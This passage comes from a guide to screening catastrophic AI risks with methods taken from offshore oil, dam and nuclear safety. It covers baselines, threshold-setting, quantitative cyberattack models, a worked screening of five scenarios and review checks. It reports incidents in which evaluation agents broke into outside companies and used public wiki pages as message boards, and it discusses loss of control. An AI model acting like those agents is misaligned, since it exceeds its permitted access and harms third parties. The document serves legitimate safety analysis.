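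Many companies avoid the question by considering only the risk that their model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies use different baselines, including human performance. If the baseline includes competitors' models, each release may look harmless while the total risk grows. Ten releases that each add 20% to the existing risk multiply it by about six. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could also excuse their own recklessness by assuming that their competitors will be reckless. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of these models existed, would prevent both problems, but nobody could hold one company responsible for the whole increase.

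### Who has the standing to set it

The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* states that in Britain, Parliament defines the public's attitude to major industrial risks, advised by experts and after consulting the people who may benefit or be harmed. Parliament then gives the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) the power to enforce the rules. According to the code, a company's own judgement isn't enough because the benefits may go to one group and the harm to another.

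The same reasoning applies to AI. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate source of risk thresholds, and Caputo and colleagues think that governments and public deliberation should determine how much risk is acceptable. An AI company knows its models best, but it profits from a lenient threshold and competes with companies that may have lenient thresholds themselves. The Bureau of Reclamation sets guidelines for its own dams, but it is a public agency that answers to Congress, and it makes no claim about what risk society should accept.

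No parliament represents everyone an AI catastrophe could harm. The people near Canvey Island could vote for the MPs who discussed the plants, but most people at risk from an American or Chinese model cannot vote in either country. An international agreement would have more legitimacy, but governments would first have to agree on a threshold. Limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000 among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite.

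Until governments act, developers set thresholds, even if they don't write them down, because they accept some level of risk with every release. Campos and colleagues therefore want companies to publish their risk tolerance, consult the public and regulators about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A screening team can help by recording who chose each threshold, why they chose it, and who bears the risk without having had a say.

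## Deciding which scenarios need a full quantitative assessment

Once a team has its estimates and thresholds, it can often decide what to do without further study. The rule in offshore oil and gas is to make an assessment more detailed only while the current one can't support the decision. HSE's staged approach for British platforms follows this rule. Similarly, *Risk assessment* (2020), from the Australian offshore safety regulator NOPSEMA, recommends simple techniques for the first pass and detailed studies where the risk or the uncertainty is high. A platform doesn't need a quantitative assessment just because it is complicated, and spending time on minor hazards leaves engineers less time for serious ones.

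If every plausible estimate of a risk is above the tolerability line, the organisation has to reduce the risk whatever a study finds, so a study is worthwhile only if it helps to choose between remedies. NOPSEMA worries that companies may put more effort into assessment methods than into preventing accidents.

The kind of study should depend on what the team doesn't know. On an offshore platform, a team worried mainly about human error could analyse workers' tasks, while a team worried mainly about a leak could model how gas spreads. If an AI team doesn't know whether its filters would stop a determined criminal group, it would learn more from 30 test campaigns than from a model of the whole attack. A full quantitative assessment makes sense when the decision depends on several uncertain quantities.

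### Whether new information would change the decision

Dam engineers record how confident they are in each estimate, and they judge confidence by whether more information would change their decision. The Bureau of Reclamation rates confidence as high if more information is unlikely to change the estimate enough to alter the team's decision, moderate if it might, and low if that is entirely possible. A team can therefore know very little about a scenario and still have high confidence, if nothing it is likely to learn would change its decision.

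Suppose three scenarios would each kill between 1 and 10 people. In the earlier example of one developer's thresholds, the tolerability line for that severity is 1 in 1,000 per year and the cut-off is 1 in 10,000.

| Scenario | Frequency range per year | Width of the range | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a million to 1 in 20,000 | Factor of 50 | High | Set aside |
| B | 1 in 500 to 1 in 2 | Factor of 250 | High | Reduce the risk |
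| C | 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 500 | Factor of 3 | Low | Study further |

Scenario C has by far the narrowest range, but it is the only one that needs a study.

The Bureau rates frequency and severity separately, which shows the team which estimate needs more analysis. In its example of a dam, engineers had low confidence in their estimate of how often the spillway gates would buckle, partly because nobody had analysed the gates with modern methods. They had high confidence in their severity estimate because the water from one broken gate would probably stay within the river's banks. They therefore planned new calculations for the gates but not for the flood.

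The test works only if the ranges reflect the team's actual uncertainty. Experts often make their ranges too narrow, and a team that wants to avoid work can declare high confidence. Teams can check their ranges by naming a finding that would reverse the decision and asking how surprising it would be. For scenario A, the finding might be a report that criminals had already tried the attack twice. The Bureau also expects teams to list any information that could improve an estimate, or to explain why none could.

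### The four outcomes

| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Screen out, with a record | The whole frequency range is below the cut-off, and the severity is low enough for the team to rely on frequency |
| Act now | The whole range is above the tolerability line, or a remedy costs less than a study |
| Assess in full | The range crosses the line, and a study could narrow it in time |
| Treat as beyond quantification and decide on severity | No feasible study could show that the scenario is below the line |

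Assessors should record why they screen out a scenario, because someone else will need those reasons later. The Bureau of Reclamation has teams write down their reasons and assumptions for each failure mode they exclude, so that a different team can check at the next review, or after an incident, whether anything has changed. NOPSEMA also says operators should not discount a hazard simply because controls are in place or planned. If an AI scenario is screened out only because of a filter, the record should name that filter so that the scenario is screened again when an engineer removes the filter.

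The grid scenario, with 10 to 100 deaths, had a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 per year before safeguards. Crediting safeguards with a tenfold reduction lowers the range to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The line for that severity is 1 in 10,000, which equals the lowest estimate, so the developer should add safeguards without waiting for a study. If a scenario's range is below the line but not entirely below the cut-off, the developer need only keep the scenario in its total and adopt any safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

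If the developer could justify a credit of 100, the grid scenario's range would run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. That range crosses the line, so a full assessment could change the decision. The Bureau would usually investigate before acting on a low-confidence estimate, which is sensible when the action is rebuilding an embankment. But an AI developer can often take a reversible step, such as switching off one of the model's tools, during the assessment.

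**Deciding on severity.** The developer in this example has a severity threshold of 1,000 deaths. For a scenario that would kill 100,000 people, a full assessment could show that the scenario fails but not that it passes, though it might still show which safeguard would help most. Scenarios are also decided on severity if nobody could narrow their range before the decision is due, even when the possible death toll is lower.

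### Dropping too much or studying too much

Suppose a team is about to drop a scenario that would kill 30 people, and a $30,000 study would reveal whether that is a mistake. If the true frequency is 1 in 1,000 per year and a cheap safeguard would remove the risk, dropping the scenario would cause an average of 0.03 avoidable deaths a year. At $10 million per life, that is a loss of $300,000 a year, so the study is worth its price if the chance that the team is wrong is greater than 1 in 10. For a scenario that would kill 900 people, the threshold is 1 in 300.

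A team can also discover more easily that it ran a needless study than that it wrongly dropped a scenario, because the study's result reveals the mistake. A wrongly dropped scenario stays off the list until a review, a precursor event or the accident itself brings it back.

This is a good argument for studying doubtful cases, but each study takes time away from the others. If each takes eight weeks and the team can run only one at a time, it will finish about six a year. Thirty doubtful scenarios would take five years, and most of the estimates would be out of date long before then. The team should therefore start with the scenarios where a wrong decision would lead to the most deaths, and skip the study wherever fixing the problem would cost less than studying it.

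### What a full assessment contains

A full assessment follows the same chain from cause to harm as a screening, but it replaces the bands with probability distributions and calculates how they combine. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as both mapping the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how harmful each path is. It finds that most work on AI does only one of these. Companies measure what their models can do, which provides inputs to a risk model but doesn't estimate deaths or financial losses. Published scenarios tend to cover a single area and seldom follow the chain to the harm.

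Touzet and colleagues also criticise published estimates for neglecting dependence between steps. For example, the skill that gets a criminal group into a network can also help it avoid detection.

SaferAI, where most of this group works, has built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack, which are among the first attempts to do both. Murray and colleagues chose the scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. The nine range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state's best hackers stealing secrets, and two involve sabotage of infrastructure. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, which gave them data but left out most of the unprecedented events that a catastrophe screening is meant to cover.

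Each model calculates

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success comes from the steps of the attack. The researchers took these from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so

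P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁),

where each term is the chance of one step given success in the step before.

With invented numbers, the effect of AI on one scenario might look like this:

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Attempts per attacker | 50 | 75 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 31% |
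| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 | 15% |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $45 million | 4.5 | 100% |

The last column is the logarithm of each multiplier divided by the logarithm of 4.5. SaferAI's models divide up the increase the same way, to show what AI changes most.

### What the cyberattack models needed

For the figures without AI, Murray and colleagues used data from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press. Most of it dated from before criminals widely used AI. One expert checked each model. The data had large gaps, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet about attacks.

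To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two tests of hacking ability: Cybench, which SaferAI's malware pilot also used, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. As in the pilot, experts gave a separate estimate for each level of difficulty that an AI might reach. One scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, had ten quantities and five levels of difficulty, so each expert faced about 50 questions. Every answer followed SaferAI's four-step format and included a written reason.

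The researchers approached 43 experts and nine agreed to take part. The exercise covered one of nine scenarios, took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. Some answers were still odd. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts, and a human expert checked for implausible values.

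A computer then fitted a curve to each answer and drew random values from the curves many times. In each draw it took all the values from the same expert, so that a pessimist's high numbers stayed together. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as damage, the average of the curve is

μ = (a + 4m + b)/6,

where *a* is its lower end, *m* its peak and *b* its upper end. If the peak is $200,000 and the curve runs from $50,000 to $2 million, the average is $475,000. The worst cases more than double it.

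### What the cyberattack models found

The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI that could solve every task in both tests increased it further. The increase from the 2025 AI was largest in the amateur email fraud scenario, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped with researching victims and writing convincing messages. None of the four quantities was consistently the main cause of the increase across the nine scenarios.

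The expected loss fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. In the simulated experts' answers, the AI of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but part of the fall came from the method, because the language model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the original data. In the damage example, a curve from $100,000 to $300,000 with the same peak has an average of $200,000, so the expected loss falls by more than half even though the best guess hasn't changed.

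In the ransomware scenario, the language model estimated some quantities up to 70% lower than the human experts did. When the quantities were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in loss could be more than ten times the language model's. The humans' distribution was also so lopsided that its average was higher than three-quarters of the simulated values. A factor of ten is a whole band on the risk matrix, and eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates for comparison. The ranking of the scenarios is therefore too uncertain to decide which attack a developer should work on first.

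The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI and that defenders don't improve. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the chance that attackers get past the developer's safeguards, the same correction that layers of protection analysis makes. A bigger limitation for screening is that the method starts from a known rate. If an attack has never happened and its baseline is zero, multiplying by the effect of AI still gives zero, so experts have to guess the number of attackers and attempts.

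### What quantification added to reactor safety

Until the mid-1960s, US regulators argued that physical barriers would keep radioactive material inside a reactor even in the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a melting core could break through the barriers of a large reactor. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely, which required estimating their probability.

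The Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the frequency of reactor accidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Analysts divided each accident into smaller events whose frequency they could estimate, such as a pump failing to start, and combined the estimates using fault trees and event trees.

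The study's most useful result was that small leaks and other seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, such as the sudden break of a large pipe. In an invented example, a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and the break melts the core 1 time in 100, so large breaks melt a core once in a million years. A small leak happens once in 100 years and melts the core 1 time in 1,000, so small leaks melt a core once in 100,000 years, or ten times as often.

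Critics attacked the study's figures, and in 1979 the Commission withdrew part of its support. That March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The study had found this kind of accident to be the most important.

The study's ranking was useful even while its totals were in dispute, although one accident doesn't prove that its probabilities were right. An AI team could get a similarly useful ranking from a model that includes ordinary failures, such as a test computer left connected to the internet, as well as sophisticated attacks.

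### Whether numbers help when nothing has happened yet

Engineers have failure records for a reactor's pumps and valves and can list most of the ways these parts break. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that language models, by contrast, work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. It finds no agreement on the best method, even though the European Union's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling.

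The best argument for both numbers and screening is that other people can dispute them. If one expert expects 20 criminal groups and another expects 2,000, they can look for evidence about criminal groups. If both had written "moderate risk", they might never have noticed they disagreed. A company can also reinterpret a verbal threshold when it becomes inconvenient, which is harder to do with a number.

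The best argument against full quantitative assessments is that a risk model can get every part right and still leave out what matters most. Suppose experts agree that AI will double an attack's chance of success. If this makes the attack so profitable that ten times as many criminals try it, losses rise by a factor of 20, but if victims respond by fixing their systems, losses may hardly rise at all. Experts who agree about each step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together. The people who built the risk model have already decided that, so the result looks like the experts' consensus when it is partly the builders' opinion. On this view, it would be better to show the experts everything known about an AI model and ask them directly how much damage they expect.

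Supporters of detailed models reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who give only a total may each be imagining a different scenario. A total also doesn't show which step a safeguard should target. These are good reasons to build the model, but its total could still be wrong, and nobody has yet checked SaferAI's models against real incidents. A team can ask for both kinds of estimate, and if the model's total differs from the experts' direct estimates by more than a factor of ten, the team should find out why before using either.

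Quantitative estimates are most reliable for comparing options within one model. If a team overestimates the number of criminal groups by a factor of ten, its expected losses will be ten times too high both with and without a new filter, but the error won't change the percentage of losses that the filter prevents. Murray and colleagues likewise see their results as useful for setting priorities. Such estimates are least reliable for proving that an unprecedented catastrophe is rarer than some tiny limit, because a single path missing from the model can add more risk than all the paths it includes.

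### What to do when numbers fail

A bounding calculation uses a limit on the possible harm instead of a probability. Suppose a company lets an AI agent order stock and spend up to $1 million a month. Whatever the agent does, it can't spend more than $12 million in a year. If the company lowers the limit to $50,000 a month, the agent can spend at most $600,000 a year. That is far below the lowest severity band, so the team can set that scenario aside without estimating its frequency. The bound fails if the agent can raise its own allowance, and it doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as ordering dangerous chemicals.

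Touzet and colleagues examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five industries combine fixed requirements for the worst events with estimates of their probability. It is hard to guarantee that current AI models meet such requirements, because developers train them instead of designing each part and can't fully explain how they work. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI whose safety developers can prove. For now, it is easier to guarantee something about a model's surroundings, for example by testing it on a computer with no network hardware.

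A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can draw on tests, physical limits and expert judgement without reducing them to one number, which makes it attractive for scenarios that cannot be quantified. But the people who write it set out to show that the system is safe, and they may not look for every way it could fail. Touzet and colleagues say that safety cases cannot replace risk models, because safety cases do not aim to cover all the scenarios or to estimate how likely and severe each one is. They suggest using risk models as evidence in a safety case. In one arrangement they describe, a regulator requires developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the work, and the regulator compares the results with limits set in advance.

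If none of these methods can justify going ahead, the developer can decide not to. Governments have banned chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines by treaty instead of setting an acceptable rate of harm. An AI developer also has milder options, such as withholding a model's weights, restricting the model to a few vetted users, or releasing it without the tool that makes the scenario possible. The record should state what evidence would justify reopening the decision, because a new safeguard or a proven physical limit could later make the scenario manageable.

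## A worked screening of five AI scenarios

In this example, a developer screens five scenarios for its current model over one year, including the tests it runs before release. The inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration and are not suitable for a real model. Published estimates support some of these inputs and contradict others.

The tolerability line is 0.01 divided by the number of deaths, which comes from HSE's figure for industrial sites, and the cut-off for screening out is a tenth of that. The distance from the line is then

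times over the line = frequency × deaths / 0.01.

The line therefore allows each scenario an average of 0.01 deaths a year, and the cut-off allows 0.001.

### Inputs and results

| Scenario | Initiating event, per year | What else has to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test agents disrupt an outside company | 1 | Nothing |
| 2. An outage stops an emergency dispatch centre | 0.01: a long outage hits a centre that relies on the model | The manual backup fails (0.01), and enough urgent calls come in for 10 people to die (0.1) |
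| 3. Criminals use the model in a cyberattack on hospitals | 1: a capable group tries | The model's refusals fail (0.1), its filters fail (0.1), and the hospitals' defences fail (0.1) |
| 4. Attackers use the model to help release a pathogen | 0.1: a group that wants to cause mass death tries | The developer's safeguards fail (0.1), outside barriers fail (0.1), and the attempt causes a pandemic (0.01) |
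| 5. Loss of control over the model kills everyone | No agreed figure | No agreed chain of steps |

Multiplying across each row gives the frequencies:

| Scenario | Deaths | Frequency per year | Average deaths per year | Compared with the line | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test agents | 0 | 1 | 0 | Does not apply | Handle as an incident and count as a precursor |
| 2. Outage | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | A hundredth of it | Screen out |
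| 3. Hospitals | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 times over | Assess in full |
| 4. Pathogen | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 times over | Act now |
| 5. Loss of control | 8 billion | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 | 80 to 800 million | 8,000 to 80 billion times over | Decide on severity |

The decisions also depend on how far the team trusts each figure. Suppose it thinks its estimates could be wrong in either direction by a factor of 5 for the outage, 28 for the hospitals and 100 for the pathogen. The whole range for the outage is then below the cut-off, the range for the hospitals includes the cut-off, and the whole range for the pathogen is above it.

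### Test agents that disrupt an outside company

A frequency of once a year was too low for 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such incidents, the earliest in April. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected them, and also describes incidents at Google and Meta. Some of OpenAI's notifications did not concern break-ins, because the agents had only used public wiki pages as message boards.

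Even these counts are probably too low. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, neither of the two it could reach had noticed the intrusion. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* quotes a former US defence official, who points out that Anthropic found the hacks because it started looking for them.

A higher count doesn't change the decision, because nobody dies in this scenario. The developer should stop the tests, tell the affected companies and fix the cause. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts, and notified the companies four days later.

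The number of incidents does matter for deadlier scenarios. If one incident in 10,000 kills someone, as in the earlier precursor calculation, one incident a year leads to a death once in 10,000 years on average. A hundred incidents a year lead to a death once in 100 years, which is the line for a single death.

The scenario could also fail the screen because of its cost. The severity scale rates $10 million of damage the same as one death, so a disruption that cost $10 million every year would be 100 times the limit.

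### An outage at a dispatch centre

AI services fail far more often than once in 100 years. OpenAI's *Increased error rate for ChatGPT* (2025) records 45 minutes of increased errors on 30 September 2025. Two days later, according to OpenAI, a faulty permissions update cut some users off from search, agents and other features for more than two hours, and full service returned after six and a half hours.

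The 0.01 can therefore only mean a long outage at a dispatch centre that cannot work normally without the model. If such a centre had one long outage a year, the frequency of the scenario would be

1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year,

which is exactly the line for 10 deaths. Fortunately, the developer can check this input more easily than any other in the screening, by finding out which of its customers run emergency services and what they use the model for.

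Supporting a failure rate of 1 in 100 for the manual backup also requires about 300 drills without a failure, or nearly six years of weekly practice. A centre with only 30 drills, all successful, can claim 1 in 10. The scenario's estimated frequency then rises to 1 in 10,000 per year, which is the cut-off, so the team has to keep the scenario.

Ten deaths is also on the border between two severity bands. If the team expected 11 deaths and read the line at the top of the band, as a cautious team would, the cut-off would be 1 in 100,000 and the scenario would again not be screened out. The team can still screen it out on the inputs given, but the record should describe the customer's backup and give the number of drills. If another emergency service starts to rely on the model, the team should screen the scenario again.

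### A cyberattack on hospitals

The initiating event here is a serious attempt to shut down several hospitals by a group with the skill and time to do it. Ordinary online crime is far more common. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024, but that count is little help in estimating how many groups would try something this ambitious.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, as in the calculation used in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The 0.1 for the filters must therefore be their failure rate on attacks that have already got past the model's refusals.

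The hospitals' defences need similar care because attackers may have more than one way in. Suppose that fraudulent emails work 1 time in 10 and software flaws also work 1 time in 10. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19,

nearly twice the 0.1 in the table. A team that had estimated only the email route would have made the scenario look half as frequent as it is.

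The factor of 28 comes from combining the uncertainty in all four inputs. Experts who estimated the parts of a cyberattack for Murray and colleagues disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Suppose, then, that the number of attempts could be wrong by a factor of 10 and each of the three probabilities by a factor of 4. If the errors are independent, the estimate could be as low as 1 in 28,000 or as high as 1 in 36. The line for 100 deaths, 1 in 10,000, falls within that range, so more information could change the decision.

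The death toll matters just as much as the frequency. If the attack killed 10 people instead of 100, the best estimate would be exactly at the line, and if it killed 1,000, the estimate would be 100 times over the line. A full assessment should therefore look at both the model and how long hospitals can care for patients without their computers.

### A pathogen release

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* offers the closest published comparison. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI gave half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, and fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had stronger protections against misuse and DNA suppliers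 had to carry out checks.

AI therefore adds 0.95 percentage points without those measures and 0.1 with them. These figures cover the whole world and a smaller death toll than the scenario's. To convert them, suppose that ten developers contribute equally and that one such epidemic in ten kills a million people:

| | Before safeguards, per year | Credit for safeguards | After safeguards, per year |
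|---|---|---|---|
| This screening | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, after conversion | About 1 in 10,000 | About 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

The results match only because two differences cancel out. The experts put the danger before safeguards at a tenth of the developer's figure, but they also gave the safeguards a tenth as much credit. Their figure for the credit is rough because it depends on the small difference between 0.3% and 0.4%. Allowing for rounding in the 0.4%, it could be anywhere from 6 to 19, still well below the developer's 100. If the developer kept its own figure for the danger but used the experts' credit for the safeguards, the scenario would be over the line by a factor of 10,000.

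*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that AI with certain abilities might raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.1% to 0.6% per year. Another version of the report, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, close to the scenario's toll. If ten developers share the added risk equally, each accounts for between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,200 per year before further safeguards, which supports the screening's figure of 1 in 1,000.

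The expert panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts the risk from weapons and cyberattacks at 12% with pragmatic safety measures. That is about 1 in 390 per year for each of ten developers, more than 250 times the screening's estimate. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 12% includes attacks that cause only financial losses.

These estimates are all opinions about events that have not happened. There is better evidence on whether AI helps beginners with the underlying knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices using language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices using models also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. This weakens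 the argument that lack of knowledge will keep most people from trying an attack, though it doesn't show that a novice could carry one out.

Measuring practical skill takes much longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of five laboratory tasks that ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. The developer should not wait for such a trial before acting, because the scenario would still be 10 times over the line even if the estimate were 100 times too high.

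That margin is less comfortable than it looks, because the estimate is a product of four guesses. If each guess were too high by a factor of 3.2, the product would be about 100 times too high. If each were too high by a factor of 5.6, the scenario would just reach the line. Someone who doubts the decision would have to argue that all four guesses err in the same direction, and the published estimates give little reason to think so.

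Reaching the line by adding safeguards would take a further credit of 1,000. A developer can rarely defend a credit above 10 for one safeguard, so it would need three more safeguards, all independent of one another and of the existing ones. The developer could more realistically remove the dangerous help from the general release, or limit it to a few vetted researchers, while the team works on a better estimate.

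### Loss of control

The line for extinction is 1 in 800 billion per year. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%.

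The question had no time limit. With the risk again spread evenly over a century and ten developers, the answers become:

| Group | 5th percentile, per developer per year | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 0 | About 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 830 |
| Language models | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 5,800 |

Kauk says that the language models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys of experts. A team that asked 241 models would therefore not have 241 independent opinions, and the models' narrow range is no reason for more confidence. The human range is a better indication of how much people don't know.

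The screening's range of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 per year is wider still, because people also disagree about timing and each developer's share. Someone who expects a 70% chance of extinction within five years, and thinks this developer accounts for 40% of it, would put the frequency at about 1 in 10 per year. At the low end, a frequency of 1 in 100 million per year for each of ten developers gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction over a century.

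Every figure in that range exceeds the threshold. Some researchers answered 0%, but the scenario would pass the screen only if they meant a total chance below about 1 in 800 million over the century. No study could support a figure that low. The developer therefore has to base its decision on severity, for example by refusing to let the model control its own training or monitoring, however unlikely a disaster seems.

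Almost any system would fail this line, so the comparison does not distinguish a model that could plausibly escape human control from one that could not. To tell them apart, the developer needs evidence about the model's abilities and its access to other systems, even though that evidence won't produce a frequency low enough to pass.

### Changing the assumptions

The table shows each scenario's ratio to the line under different assumptions. A ratio below 1 is under the line, and the cut-off is 0.1.

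| Assumption | Outage | Hospitals | Pathogen | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | At least 8,000 |
| Refusals and filters count as one safeguard | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 | At least 8,000 |
| Ten similar developers | 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | At least 80,000 |
| Line with a slope of −2 | 0.002 | 20 | 20 million | At least 1.3 trillion |
| US dam guidelines | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 to 100,000 |

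If the same disguised request can fool both the refusals and the filters, they count as one safeguard. The developer can then claim only one credit of 10, and the estimated frequency of the hospital attack rises to 1 in 100 per year. With one fewer uncertain input, the range narrows to a factor of about 21, so even the low end is about 1 in 2,000 per year, five times the threshold. The decision changes from "assess in full" to "act now".

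The safeguards don't have to fail together every time for this to happen. In the earlier example, the filter missed 40% of the attacks that got past the refusals, so the combined failure probability was 0.04. At that probability, the hospital attack would have a frequency of 1 in 250 per year, and even the low end, about 1 in 5,000, would be above the screening threshold. A full assessment should therefore start by testing the refusals and filters together.

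If the same cut-off of 1 in 10,000 per year applies to the whole industry, ten developers that each have an outage risk of 1 in 100,000 per year together reach it, so the scenario stays in. A regulator could therefore be right to keep a scenario that every developer was right to drop.

Multiplying by ten assumes that the developers' risks are separate, which they may not be. The testing firm Irregular worked on the evaluations behind incidents at both Anthropic and Meta, and in both cases a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. Likewise, if several developers rent computers from the same cloud company, one failure could take all their models offline. A dispatch centre that planned to switch to another of these developers' models would then have no backup.

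Using a steeper line changes none of the decisions. A line with a slope of −2 through HSE's figure sets the limit at 0.5 per year divided by the square of the number of deaths. It crosses the original line at 50 deaths, so it is more lenient for the outage and stricter for the other three scenarios. The range for the hospital attack still crosses the line, because its low estimate of 1 in 28,000 per year is below the 1 in 20,000 allowed for 100 deaths. The pathogen release goes from 1,000 times over the line to 20 million times over.

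If the cut-off is set ten times below the limits in the US dam guidelines, the outage stays in the screening and the hospital attack needs action now. The pathogen release is only 10 times above the guidelines' minimum of 1 in a million, so its range crosses the line and the decision becomes "assess in full". The lowest estimates for loss of control pass, but no study could show that they are right, so the developer still has to base the decision on severity.

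Three of the five decisions therefore depend on whose limits the developer adopts. The most worrying change is to the pathogen release decision, which becomes more lenient only because the limits in the dam guidelines stop tightening at 1,000 deaths. The developer should not use that cutoff to justify waiting.

### Which inputs decide the outcome

The answer for the outage depends on whether any emergency service relies on the model and how well its backup works. A tenfold error in either input would keep the scenario on the list. The developer and its customer can check both within weeks.

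For the hospital attack, the most important inputs are how many capable groups will try and how often the two model-side safeguards fail together. The developer can measure the joint failure rate with test campaigns, but it has little control over how many groups try and may never know that number to within a factor of ten. If attempts fell to one every ten years, the best estimate would be at the line, and the range would still cross it.

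No single input determines the screening result for the pathogen release. Even if attempts were 100 times rarer than the team thinks, the scenario would still exceed the threshold by a factor of 10, so the developer would learn more from comparing ways to reduce the risk than from refining the estimate. For loss of control, the result depends on the choice to treat extinction as unacceptable however low its estimated frequency, and the record should include who made that choice.

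## Judging a finished screening

A finished screening is usually a list of scenarios with a decision beside each. The board members, regulators and members of the public who rely on it seldom helped make it, but they can find many of its faults with seven checks. The order matters because each check depends on earlier ones. For example, readers can't tell whether a frequency is right if the screening doesn't state its scope.

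| Check | What the reviewer does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Finds the model version, the period and whose risk the figures cover | A frequency with no time unit or no named model |
| 2. Splitting | Adds up the scenarios that lead to similar harm | Every scenario passes, but the total does not |
| 3. Frequencies | Follows a sample of numbers back to a record, a test or a named expert | "Judgement" with no reasons, or a figure copied from another screening |
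| 4. Safeguards | Asks how often one safeguard fails when another has already failed | Separate failure rates multiplied together |
| 5. Thresholds | Compares the date of the thresholds with the date of the first estimates | A threshold that moved after the results came in |
| 6. Dropped scenarios | Reads the list of what the team set aside, with the reasons | No list, or "controls are in place" as the only reason |
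| 7. Reopening | Looks for an expiry date and the changes that would end it sooner | A date already past, or a promise to review "periodically" |

The second check takes a few minutes. Suppose a developer has set aside 60 scenarios that would each kill 1 to 10 people, and the frequency range for each ends just below the cut-off of 1 in 10,000 per year. Their combined frequency could be as high as about 6 in 1,000 per year, or once in 167 years, which is six times the tolerability line of 1 in 1,000 per year.

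For the third check, the reviewer should choose the sample of numbers at random, since a team will naturally offer its best-documented ones. If a tenth of the numbers have no support, a sample of 10 will include at least one of them 65% of the time, and a sample of 22 will do so 90% of the time. The earlier example screening of five scenarios would fail this check because its inputs are invented.

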